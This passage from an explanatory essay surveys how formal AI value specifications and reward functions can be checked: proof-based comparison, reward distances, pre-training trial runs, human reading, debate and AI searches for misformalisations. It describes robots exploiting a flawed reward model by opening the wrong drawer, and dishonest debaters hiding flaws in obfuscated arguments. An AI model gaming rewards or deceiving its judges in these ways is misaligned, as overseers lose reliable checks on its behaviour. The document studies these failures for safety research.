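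A year later the proportion was very different. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, trained two models to write each requirement on a program's output twice, once as a plain logical statement and once in a form that Lean can run. In one problem, a program must report whether a list contains at least two consecutive numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. The logical version requires that

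sum = n × k for some whole number n

A computer can't try every n, so the runnable version checks each of the list's finitely many stretches to see whether k divides its sum. A proof that the two versions always agree lets testers learn about the first by running the second. For the list 23, 2, 4, 6, 7 and k = 6, the right answer is yes, because 2 + 4 = 6.

For 99.2% of the specifications that had passed the automatic checks, an AI proof system proved the two versions equivalent.

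| Work | Versions compared | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | An AI system's specification and a hidden human one | At most 1.9% |
| VERINA | An AI system's specification and a human reference | At most 3.7% |
| AUXSPEC | A logical and a runnable version by the same AI system | 99.2% of those that had passed tests and review by AI judges |

Better provers explain part of the change. The 2026 system broke each theorem into smaller ones and proved them one at a time. A typical proof ran to 112 lines when the two versions had separate definitions. A failed proof in 2025 had shown very little, but the 2026 system settled almost every case. When it failed to find a proof for the two trained models' specifications, it found an input on which the versions disagreed, except in one case that Lean's axioms could not decide.

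But the 2026 task was also easier. The same model wrote both versions, and it was told to make the runnable version follow the structure of the logical one clause by clause so that the proof would be simple. For about a third of the problems in the training collection, Lean could derive the runnable version automatically, which guarantees that the two agree. The proof system was also given only specifications that had already passed tests. Wang and colleagues tried their models on VERINA's problems too, but scored them by testing, so the results do not show how often the newer provers could match a specification to one written by someone else.

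The features that make these proofs easy also make agreement less informative. A human expert reviewed 300 problems from the collection, all of which had passed the tests and the AI judges. Of the 14 mistakes found in the specifications, the reviewer alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. In each of the nine cases that only the reviewer found, a complete proof had already shown that the two versions agreed, because both contained the same mistake.

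The proof attempts still found two mistakes that the reviewer had missed. One was a statement of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where the arrow means "implies" and the double arrow means "exactly when". The writer meant that A and B should agree for every i below n. Lean reads it as

(i < n → A) ↔ B

When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the statement requires B to be true. No output can satisfy this, even though the line looks correct to a person.

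In a separate review of 100 specifications written by the trained models, experts found mistakes in ten. All the mistakes, such as a missing limit on the size of a number, were in the description of which inputs are allowed. The model writes that description only once, and the equivalence theorem assumes it. Comparing the two versions is therefore a poor check on anything they share.

Two teams formalising a value specification should therefore work separately from the beginning, including on their assumptions about physics and people. Their situation would then be closer to that in CLEVER, where proofs were rare, than to that in AUXSPEC. Ye and colleagues criticise CLEVER's design because a developer who already had a correct specification would have little reason to write another. The two teams would have no such reference. Neither version would have a better claim to be correct, so if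 they disagreed, people would have to work out which one was wrong.

### Measuring the distance between two goals

Two teams could also produce different specifications without either making a mistake. If one team models Alice's brain and the other models Bob's, their formulas will not be equivalent, but both might lead to good futures. People would then want to know how much an AI maximising one formula could lose by the other team's standard. If the two scores differ by at most η for every action, the loss is at most 2η, by the same argument that limited regret when every estimate was close.

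The difference between two specifications' scores can be a misleading measure of how much they disagree. If one scores actions from 0 to 1 and the other multiplies those scores by 100, the numbers are far apart but the ranking is identical. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can also be almost equal everywhere and still rank behaviour in opposite orders. Multiplying any reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces such a pair.

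Researchers have developed distances between reward functions that avoid this problem and don't require training an AI on either function. Training is expensive and can hide a mistake. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an AI that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The AI goes to A in training, as it should. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

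Their distance, called EPIC, ignores scale and also ignores shaping. Developers often shape a reward by adding points for progress, so that an AI learns faster. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward when action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ for the discount factor. Shaping gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each step. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a robot walks from a start to a corridor and then to a goal, with potentials of 0, 4 and 0. The first step gains 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 points. The second gains 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 points, which count as −2 because they come one step later. The total is zero, so the bonus does not make this route more or less attractive. In general, the additions over an endless sequence of steps come to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the AI does. They can't change which behaviour is best, so a distance should not count them.

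EPIC removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The three averages measure how rewarding it usually is to leave s′, to leave s, and to take any step at all. A high potential at s lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it. EPIC then takes a sample of steps and calculates ρ, the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over those steps:

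distance(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Correlation does not depend on scale. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, 0.1 when ρ is 0.98, and 1 when the functions are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls such a measure a pseudometric, because two functions that give different numbers can be at distance 0.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If an AI behaves optimally for R₂, its regret according to R₁ is at most

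16 × K × (typical size of R₁) × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is large enough that optimal behaviour never makes any step more than K times as likely as it was in the sample. It is similar to the k that limited the expected error of an AI's estimates. Suppose K is 10, γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1. The AI's total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so its regret can never exceed 20. A distance of 0.01 only lowers that limit to 16.

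EPIC's random draws can also combine states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from real robots was not trained on such steps, so its scores for them are likely to be meaningless, and the distance will be unreliable. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw steps that are at least nearly possible. In simulations of navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained systems much better than EPIC did.

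STARC also ignores differences in how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action. An action that gives 10 points with a probability of one in ten has the same average reward as one that always gives 1 point. If the odds are fixed, both rewards lead to the same choices. STARC standardises each function to remove these differences, along with those in shaping and scale, and then measures how far apart the standardised functions are.

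| Distance | Needs a model of the environment | Proven connection with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Upper bound if the AI behaves optimally |
| DARD | Yes | None from its authors |
| STARC | Yes | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret |

STARC's upper bound also covers an AI that improves its score without reaching the best possible one. EPIC has no bound this general, according to Skalse and colleagues. STARC's lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, some way of optimising one function does badly by the other. A distance that ignores the environment can't guarantee this, because the AI's actions might have no effect there, in which case it can't do badly by either function.

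A drawback of STARC is that its result depends on the model of the environment. If the ticket's odds change from one in ten to one in five, the two rewards are no longer equivalent. Under EPIC, they would have counted as different even at the original odds. A powerful AI could change many such odds, so two value specifications that are close under today's conditions might not stay close.

Ignoring scale can also be a mistake when comparing functions that are only parts of a specification. QACI averages the scoring functions from many hypotheses. Dividing one of them by ten leaves its own ranking unchanged but reduces its influence on the average.

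Calculating any of these distances requires each function's scores on a sample of steps, and a tester can't compute even one score from a value specification that can't be run. A proof can sometimes replace the sample. Suppose two versions of QACI differ only in how they measure simplicity, and the change moves 5% of the total weight from some hypotheses to others. Each hypothesis gives an action a score between 0 and 1, so no action's final score can change by more than 0.05. An AI that maximises one version will therefore choose an action that scores at most 0.10 below the best action under the other.

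This theorem doesn't require anyone to know what the person in QACI would answer. But nobody can calculate how much of the weight a new measure of simplicity would move, and it might be nearly all.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows the true reward, developers could train several reward functions with different methods or data and measure the distances between them to see which ones are close together. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. For value specifications, this would again depend on the methods having different weaknesses.

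### Scoring a few hundred trial runs

Developers who can score some behaviour have a check that needs far fewer resources. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn from Robometer, an AI model that uses images of a robot at work to score how well it followed an instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points.

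Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures overall and that success rises during training. Robometer, a reward model, passed both checks. In most of its early failures, the robot achieved almost nothing and got a low score, so Robometer looked accurate. But opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, nearly as high as the 0.64 for opening the right one.

Training of this kind makes a run more likely the higher it scores. In the idealised form that Luo and colleagues use,

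new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Before training, 17% of runs succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways, with an average score for those other failures of about 0.18. If every run had its group's average score and β were 1, these proportions would become about 23%, 18% and 58%. Success and wrong-drawer runs both become more common, at the expense of the low-scoring failures.

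This suggests a test that developers can do before training. They let the untrained robot attempt the task, label and score each run, and compare the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the alternatives. If the wrong-object runs score higher, training should make them more common. In the drawer task, the alternatives were all other outcomes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy instead, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the red cube.

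| Task and reward | Wrong-object runs' average score | Average score of competing runs | Wrong-object runs before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, corrected reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

To correct the reward, the researchers edited the simulated scene before Robometer scored it. They returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. The small rise in the second row was no larger than the rise when they trained the robot on the simulator's own record of success.

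The test's prediction was right in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The test needed between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training a robot once. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the share of runs involving the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training in simulation.

The formula guarantees the prediction only for weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring runs matter more than the averages. In some of the experiments, the wrong-object runs had the highest scores, and the robot's success rate eventually fell. Training can also produce behaviour that never occurred in the trial runs, so the test can't label or score it.

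A value specification has no counterpart to this test, because its designers can't score even one plan. They could have the AI compute its estimate, Û, for a few hundred plans and have people label the same plans as good or bad. That might reveal a gross error, such as high estimates for obviously harmful plans. But either a wrong definition or a wrong estimate could cause such an error, so the designers would not know which to repair.

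A tester who already knows the right values can sometimes check an AI's values with very few questions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can establish alignment across infinitely many environments. For example, a tester who knows the correct order of 100 options, and knows that the AI's preferences are consistent, can check the AI's ranking by asking about the 99 neighbouring pairs. A tester who had to discover the order by comparing pairs could need at least 525 questions. People writing a value specification don't know the right order, so they can't tell which 99 pairs to ask about or whether the answers are correct.

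## Human reading of formal specifications, and debate as an aid

People can read a specification and judge whether it means what they want, even without an answer key. Other checks also depend on such judgements, because someone has to decide which theorems a good specification should imply, or which of two conflicting specifications is wrong. When people use a proof assistant, for example, the software checks that a proof establishes its statement, while people check that the statement is the one they intended.

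Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, presents two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's last theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the lines, because a false statement can be well formed, and would reject only an attempt to prove them.

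### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement that people have to read takes up one or two of them. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

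The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. The communities put it in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

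The statement is short because the symbol ζ stands for a long chain of definitions. Textbooks begin with a series,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which works when the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeros in the hypothesis lie where this series has no finite sum, so Mathlib needs another definition. Mathlib's *Even Hurwitz zeta functions* builds a more general family of functions, and ζ is a special case. Roughly, the steps for ζ are:

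1. For each x > 0, add up e^(−πn²x) over all whole numbers n, positive and negative. This sum is a theta function.
2. Apply a Mellin transform, an integral that turns a function of x into a function of s. With some corrections to make the integral work, this gives the "completed" zeta function, Λ(s).
3. Divide Λ(s) by π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2), where Γ extends the factorial to complex numbers.

Readers don't need to recognise ζ from these steps, and few would. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* includes proofs that the result equals the textbook series wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the rest of the complex plane has both properties, so a reader who understands them knows what Mathlib's ζ means everywhere except at 1.

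The zeta function ζ(s) is undefined at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Because Lean sets 1 ÷ 0 = 0, its value for ζ(1) is about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe this construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They recall that the first version of the Riemann hypothesis Loeffler announced did not exclude s = 1. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If Lean's arbitrary value for ζ(1) had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's clause-by-clause guide to the release, proves in Lean that the missing condition made no difference, because −0.977 is not 0.

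Alpöge's release also proves a version of the hypothesis for relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. One of its statements covers zeros s whose real part satisfies 0 < Re(s) < 1. According to Artificial Wasteland, changing the first "<" to "≤" would make that statement false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

Identical text can change its meaning if the definitions it relies on change. On 25 November, Anthropic researchers posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals. But the new proof uses a different version of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland saying that nobody on his side had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

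Other famous mathematical statements require much more reading. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

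A value specification doesn't provide this kind of evidence. It defines a score but contains no claim that would become unprovable if the definition were wrong. People would have to add such claims themselves, as in the theorems about QACI.

### How often readers miss mistakes

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) tested careful expert reading in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, they wrote the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They mostly chose theorems that were easy to state, and 36 of the 50 belonged to the easiest of five grades. Mathematicians with experience of Lean then reviewed every statement in depth for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and misunderstandings of the paper.

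The team next asked AI systems to audit each file three times. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing significant. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation, so the human review had missed a mistake in at least 22% of the statements. For the other seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption it needed. One of these theorems has an inequality with the logarithm of a quantity ℓ on one side, which fails when ℓ = 1 because the logarithm is then 0. The paper did not exclude that case.

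Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a mathematician reading the paper would supply them without noticing. This habit makes papers readable, but it also makes people poor at checking formal text, where a missing condition really is missing. Browning and colleagues also mention FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements that had received 511 corrections by October 2026. (Some corrections may concern the same statement, so this isn't quite an error rate of 14%.)

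Readers do worse when they have to predict what a specification will allow a machine to do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and formulas that a robot team's plans had to satisfy. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which describes what must happen always or eventually within certain times. For each one, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no such plan existed. They were right 45% of the time on average, while random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

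Participants were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, probably because a dangerous formula can contain only sensible requirements. For example, a team can satisfy "reach the flag and avoid every opponent" without bringing the flag home. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

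Siu and colleagues also describe earlier studies of computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification referred to real things, they often reasoned about those things as they would in everyday life instead of following the logic. This could be a serious problem for value specifications, which use words such as "person", "question" and "answer" for mathematical objects that may behave quite differently.

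Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar bias among 86 Python programmers. Each programmer read short functions along with assertions (conditions that a function's result should satisfy) that a language model had written. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

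In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion compares numbers i and j only "if i != j", which means their values must differ. The writer should have required their positions in the list to differ instead. For the list 3, 3 and a threshold of 1, the right answer is yes, but the assertion rejects that answer because it never compares the two 3s.

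These figures make one reader's approval weak evidence. Suppose that 80% of specifications are correct before anyone reads them. A reader with the accuracy of these programmers would approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so the chance that an approved specification is correct would be

(0.8 × 0.74) ÷ (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.51) ≈ 85%

More readers would help only to the extent that they miss different mistakes. Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and made the programmers more confident than having no explanation did.

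### Eight checks for a reward function

Readers may do better if they know what to look for. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight checks and applied them to research on training self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

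| Check | What a reader looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of for good results | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 publications, and arguably in two more |
| Wrong preferences | A higher score for something that people agree is worse | Seven of nine reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
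| Wrong attitude to risk | Gambles that people would refuse | All nine accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, but one car stayed in the middle of the track when it should not have |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but don't affect the score | A warning example: ignoring passengers' comfort |
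| Redundant attributes | Results that count twice | A warning example: penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Rewards that designers adjusted until training went well | All eight teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the publication | Nine of the ten publications studied in detail |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven reward functions gave the crashing car the higher score, probably because it had collected rewards for progress before crashing.

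A reward function can pass that check and still fail the third. Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. The car prefers parking to a certain crash, as it should. But if p is the chance of a successful trip, driving and parking are equally good when

100p − 10(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/11. The car would therefore rather drive than stay parked even if it crashed on nine trips out of ten. By this test, the most cautious of the nine reward functions would approve of a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

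A reader could do all of this without training a car, by imagining a few drives and adding up their rewards. People can't add up the scores of a value specification, so the second and third checks would need proofs. The third would still have been a useful question to ask about MetaEthical.AI, whose ranking of outcomes could not compare a middling outcome with a gamble. The check for an incomplete description needs no scores, and QACI fails it because its signature and its measure of simplicity are still undecided.

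### Reading a definition of what is good

Mathematicians agree about what the Riemann hypothesis claims, so readers can check the Lean version against that shared understanding. When a paper in the Annals dataset was ambiguous, Browning and colleagues could ask its authors what they had meant. People who write a value specification can also explain what they meant by a formula, and a reader can check the formula against the explanation. A reader could find the mistake in QACI's definition of the future this way. But the writers chose an indirect definition because they could not say directly which outcomes are good, so they can't tell a reader whether the definition they intended would lead to good outcomes.

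People who understand the formula may also disagree about what it should mean. Two readers of Christiano's 2012 definition could agree about every symbol and still disagree about whether the person in the deliberation should be able to feel hunger. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a utility function serves the interests of the people it affects, even for driving.

Few people can read these specifications. A reader of QACI needs some knowledge of the theory of computation, quantum physics, cryptography and the philosophy behind the proposal, and even interested readers struggled with it. Experts have reviewed Mathlib's definition of ζ, and mathematicians can notice errors in it when they use it to prove other theorems. Nobody else uses QACI's location function, so there are fewer chances to find a mistake in it.

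Mathlib suggests a way to make the reading easier. Designers could prove a few simple facts that determine a construction's meaning, so that readers don't have to follow every step. For QACI, they might try to prove that if a world contains the question file exactly once, Loc gives most of its weight to that place. A reader could then examine this theorem instead of the definition. The theorem would need a condition on the length of the file, because Loc's penalty for a wrong location is small when the file is short. Readers would learn more about Loc from finding out which conditions are necessary than from its formula.

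### Debate about a single step

A person who can't check 10,000 lines of a specification may still be able to settle a disagreement about one of them. In the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards each system for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's mistakes.

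Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 10³⁰ steps. The first debater gives the result and the state of the computation halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the second debater points to a half that does. The first debater then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way. Each round halves the part in dispute, so after about 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

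Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. With one adviser instead of two debaters, the judge could answer only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof.

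An adviser can prove that a number has a factor below 1,000 by naming one. Proving that the first player in a long board game can force a win is much harder, because the proof has to cover every reply by the opponent. In a debate, one system makes the moves it claims will win and the other makes the best replies, so the judge sees only one game.

Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, the judge identified 88.9% of the digits, compared with 59.4% for randomly chosen pixels.

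The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the disputed computation, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more. The computation can depend on human judgements at many steps, but the judge has to supply only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is. The result also covers judgements that vary at random, provided small changes in their probabilities have a limited effect on the answer.

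This still takes too much computation for a value specification. An honest debater would have to simulate half a million years of a person's deliberation to say what they would be thinking halfway through a million years of it. An AI that could do that would not need to estimate the verdict. The debaters would also need an accurate model of the person, which they can't get by arguing.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

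A debater who can't run the computation has to rely on arguments about it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem with this, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the false one, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong.

Fast tests can show that a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes isn't prime without revealing either factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor up to its square root. It splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. To reach the factor by repeated halving, it would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row, so it will almost certainly lose.

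In this case, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test instead. But an AI's belief about what people would conclude after long reflection might come from patterns in a huge amount of data, with no short argument for it that a judge could check.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a probability it thinks is wrong and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

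The estimator therefore doesn't have to locate the flaw. If the prover divides the search for factors into 1,000 ranges, the estimator can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will have trouble showing that any of these estimates is badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing as its opponent, if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if very small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The argument about factors is not stable. If 1,000 independent claims must all be true and each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An argument that averages 1,000 pieces of evidence is more stable, because lowering each by 0.1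 percentage points lowers the average by the same amount.

The requirement also means that an honest prover may be unable to establish a true claim if every argument for it is unstable. Long chains of reasoning about a deliberation might often be unstable, since changing one early conclusion could change everything that follows.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. For any function that a circuit with s logic gates can compute, the judge needs to inspect at most about log₂ s + 3 bits, which is about 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates. This result does not solve the problem of finding honest debaters who know which bits matter.

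Debate has had mixed results in experiments with human judges. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about stories they had too little time to read. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that people who could not see a story answered 88% of questions correctly after language models debated the answers, compared with 60% without help. The researchers knew the right answers in both studies, so they could tell whether debate had helped.

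Debate may be more useful for examining the text of a value specification than for predicting its verdict. If one debater claimed that QACI's formula for the future matches its explanation, the other could point to the case where the formula fails, a universe that splits into two branches. A judge could check this with a short calculation, without understanding the rest of QACI. Readers tend to approve specifications that look right, but a debater who wins by finding a counterexample has a reason to look further.

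Some disputes would end in a moral question, such as whether the person in the deliberation should be able to suffer. The 2023 theorem treats the human judgements used in a computation as correct by definition, so it can't help when two careful judges would give different answers.

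## Using AI to search for mistakes in a specification

An AI can look for a counterexample without an opponent or a judge. Developers give it the formal statement and ask it to satisfy the statement in any way it can. If it succeeds far more easily than expected, the statement may not match what its writers meant.

An AI can search for mistakes by optimising against the specification while mistakes are still harmless. Searching for the highest score leads directly to the rare plan that is scored too highly, which random sampling would miss. People have the most experience with this method in formal mathematics, although they mostly ran the searches to find proofs rather than mistakes.

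### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement of problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle proved it without help, although the problem had been open for nearly 30 years.

One case of the problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Much depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each. If it does, the available numbers are

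1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each of these numbers is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. For example, the numbers before 16 add up to 26. Every whole number is therefore a sum of this kind. Without the 1s, this argument fails at the first step, because nothing adds up to 1 or 2.

Aristotle had proved the easier version, with the 1s. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom put its difficulty at the level of a mathematical competition. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three others, and the proof appears to have no bearing on it. Erdős posed only the easier one in two collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that he meant the harder one and miswrote it. Bloom also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it. *Faults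 in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) is more definite, calling the statement a misformalisation, weaker than Erdős intended, that nobody detected until an AI found a trivial proof.

The Lean statement also contained an extra condition by mistake, and Aristotle's proof never used it. An unused condition is another reason to reread the statement.

Alexeev's work with Aristotle on other Erdős problems exposed smaller errors. The formal version of Problem 56 lacked some of the problem's conditions. Problem 480 concerns how close two terms of a sequence must come when they are n places apart. Its formal version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, which let a solver compare a term with itself.

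Kevin Buzzard first responded to the proof of problem 124 by saying that someone who knew the problem should check the statement. He also remarked that the proof was very short, and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have such short proofs. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that there is no theorem that natural problems need long proofs, so nobody can rule out a three-page proof of Fermat's last theorem.

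An easy success is therefore only evidence, and it becomes weaker as AI improves. Suppose that 3% of statements are too weak, and that an AI quickly proves all of these and 1% of the faithful ones. The chance that a quickly proved statement is too weak is

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 76%

If a better AI quickly proves 20% of the faithful statements, the chance falls to about 13%.

### The Formal Conjectures project

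The statement of problem 124 came from Formal Conjectures, an open collection that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes how AI helps correct the collection. Human reviewers check each new statement, and DeepMind's prover AlphaProof looks for mistakes before the project accepts it. AlphaProof and other provers then regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. People inspect the results, which mostly reveal misformalisations, and revise the statements before the next run.

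Some revisions lead to changes in the original source. Erdős problem 978 is about whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. Repeated attempts to formalise it showed that the problem needed several more conditions, which Bloom's website now includes.

Firsching and colleagues sort 291 corrected misformalisations into three levels and six types. At the translation level, the informal text is clear but the formal version does not match it. At the underspecified level, the informal text is accurate but omits details. At the source level, the informal text is not what its author intended.

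| Level | Type | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket applied a limit to an equation instead of to one side of it |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term, so no polynomial qualified |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The formal version left out a condition that the text states |
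| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The text meant only sufficiently large numbers |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | "At most" became "equal to" between one paper and the next |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős omitted an upper limit, which made the problem trivial |

Browning and colleagues counted 511 fixes to 3,604 statements by October 2026. These figures don't give an error rate, partly because some statements needed several fixes. Problem 128, for example, had a missing word, a misplaced variable and a faulty inequality. The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet. The number of statements depends on what is included, and Firsching and colleagues reach 7,559 by counting tests and supporting results.

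An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements found that at least 14 did not faithfully express the intended problem. Seven of these had shifted in meaning but were still at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. All 100 came from the parts of the collection that don't contain open problems, and 34 were simple tests of definitions, so the rate for open problems could be higher.

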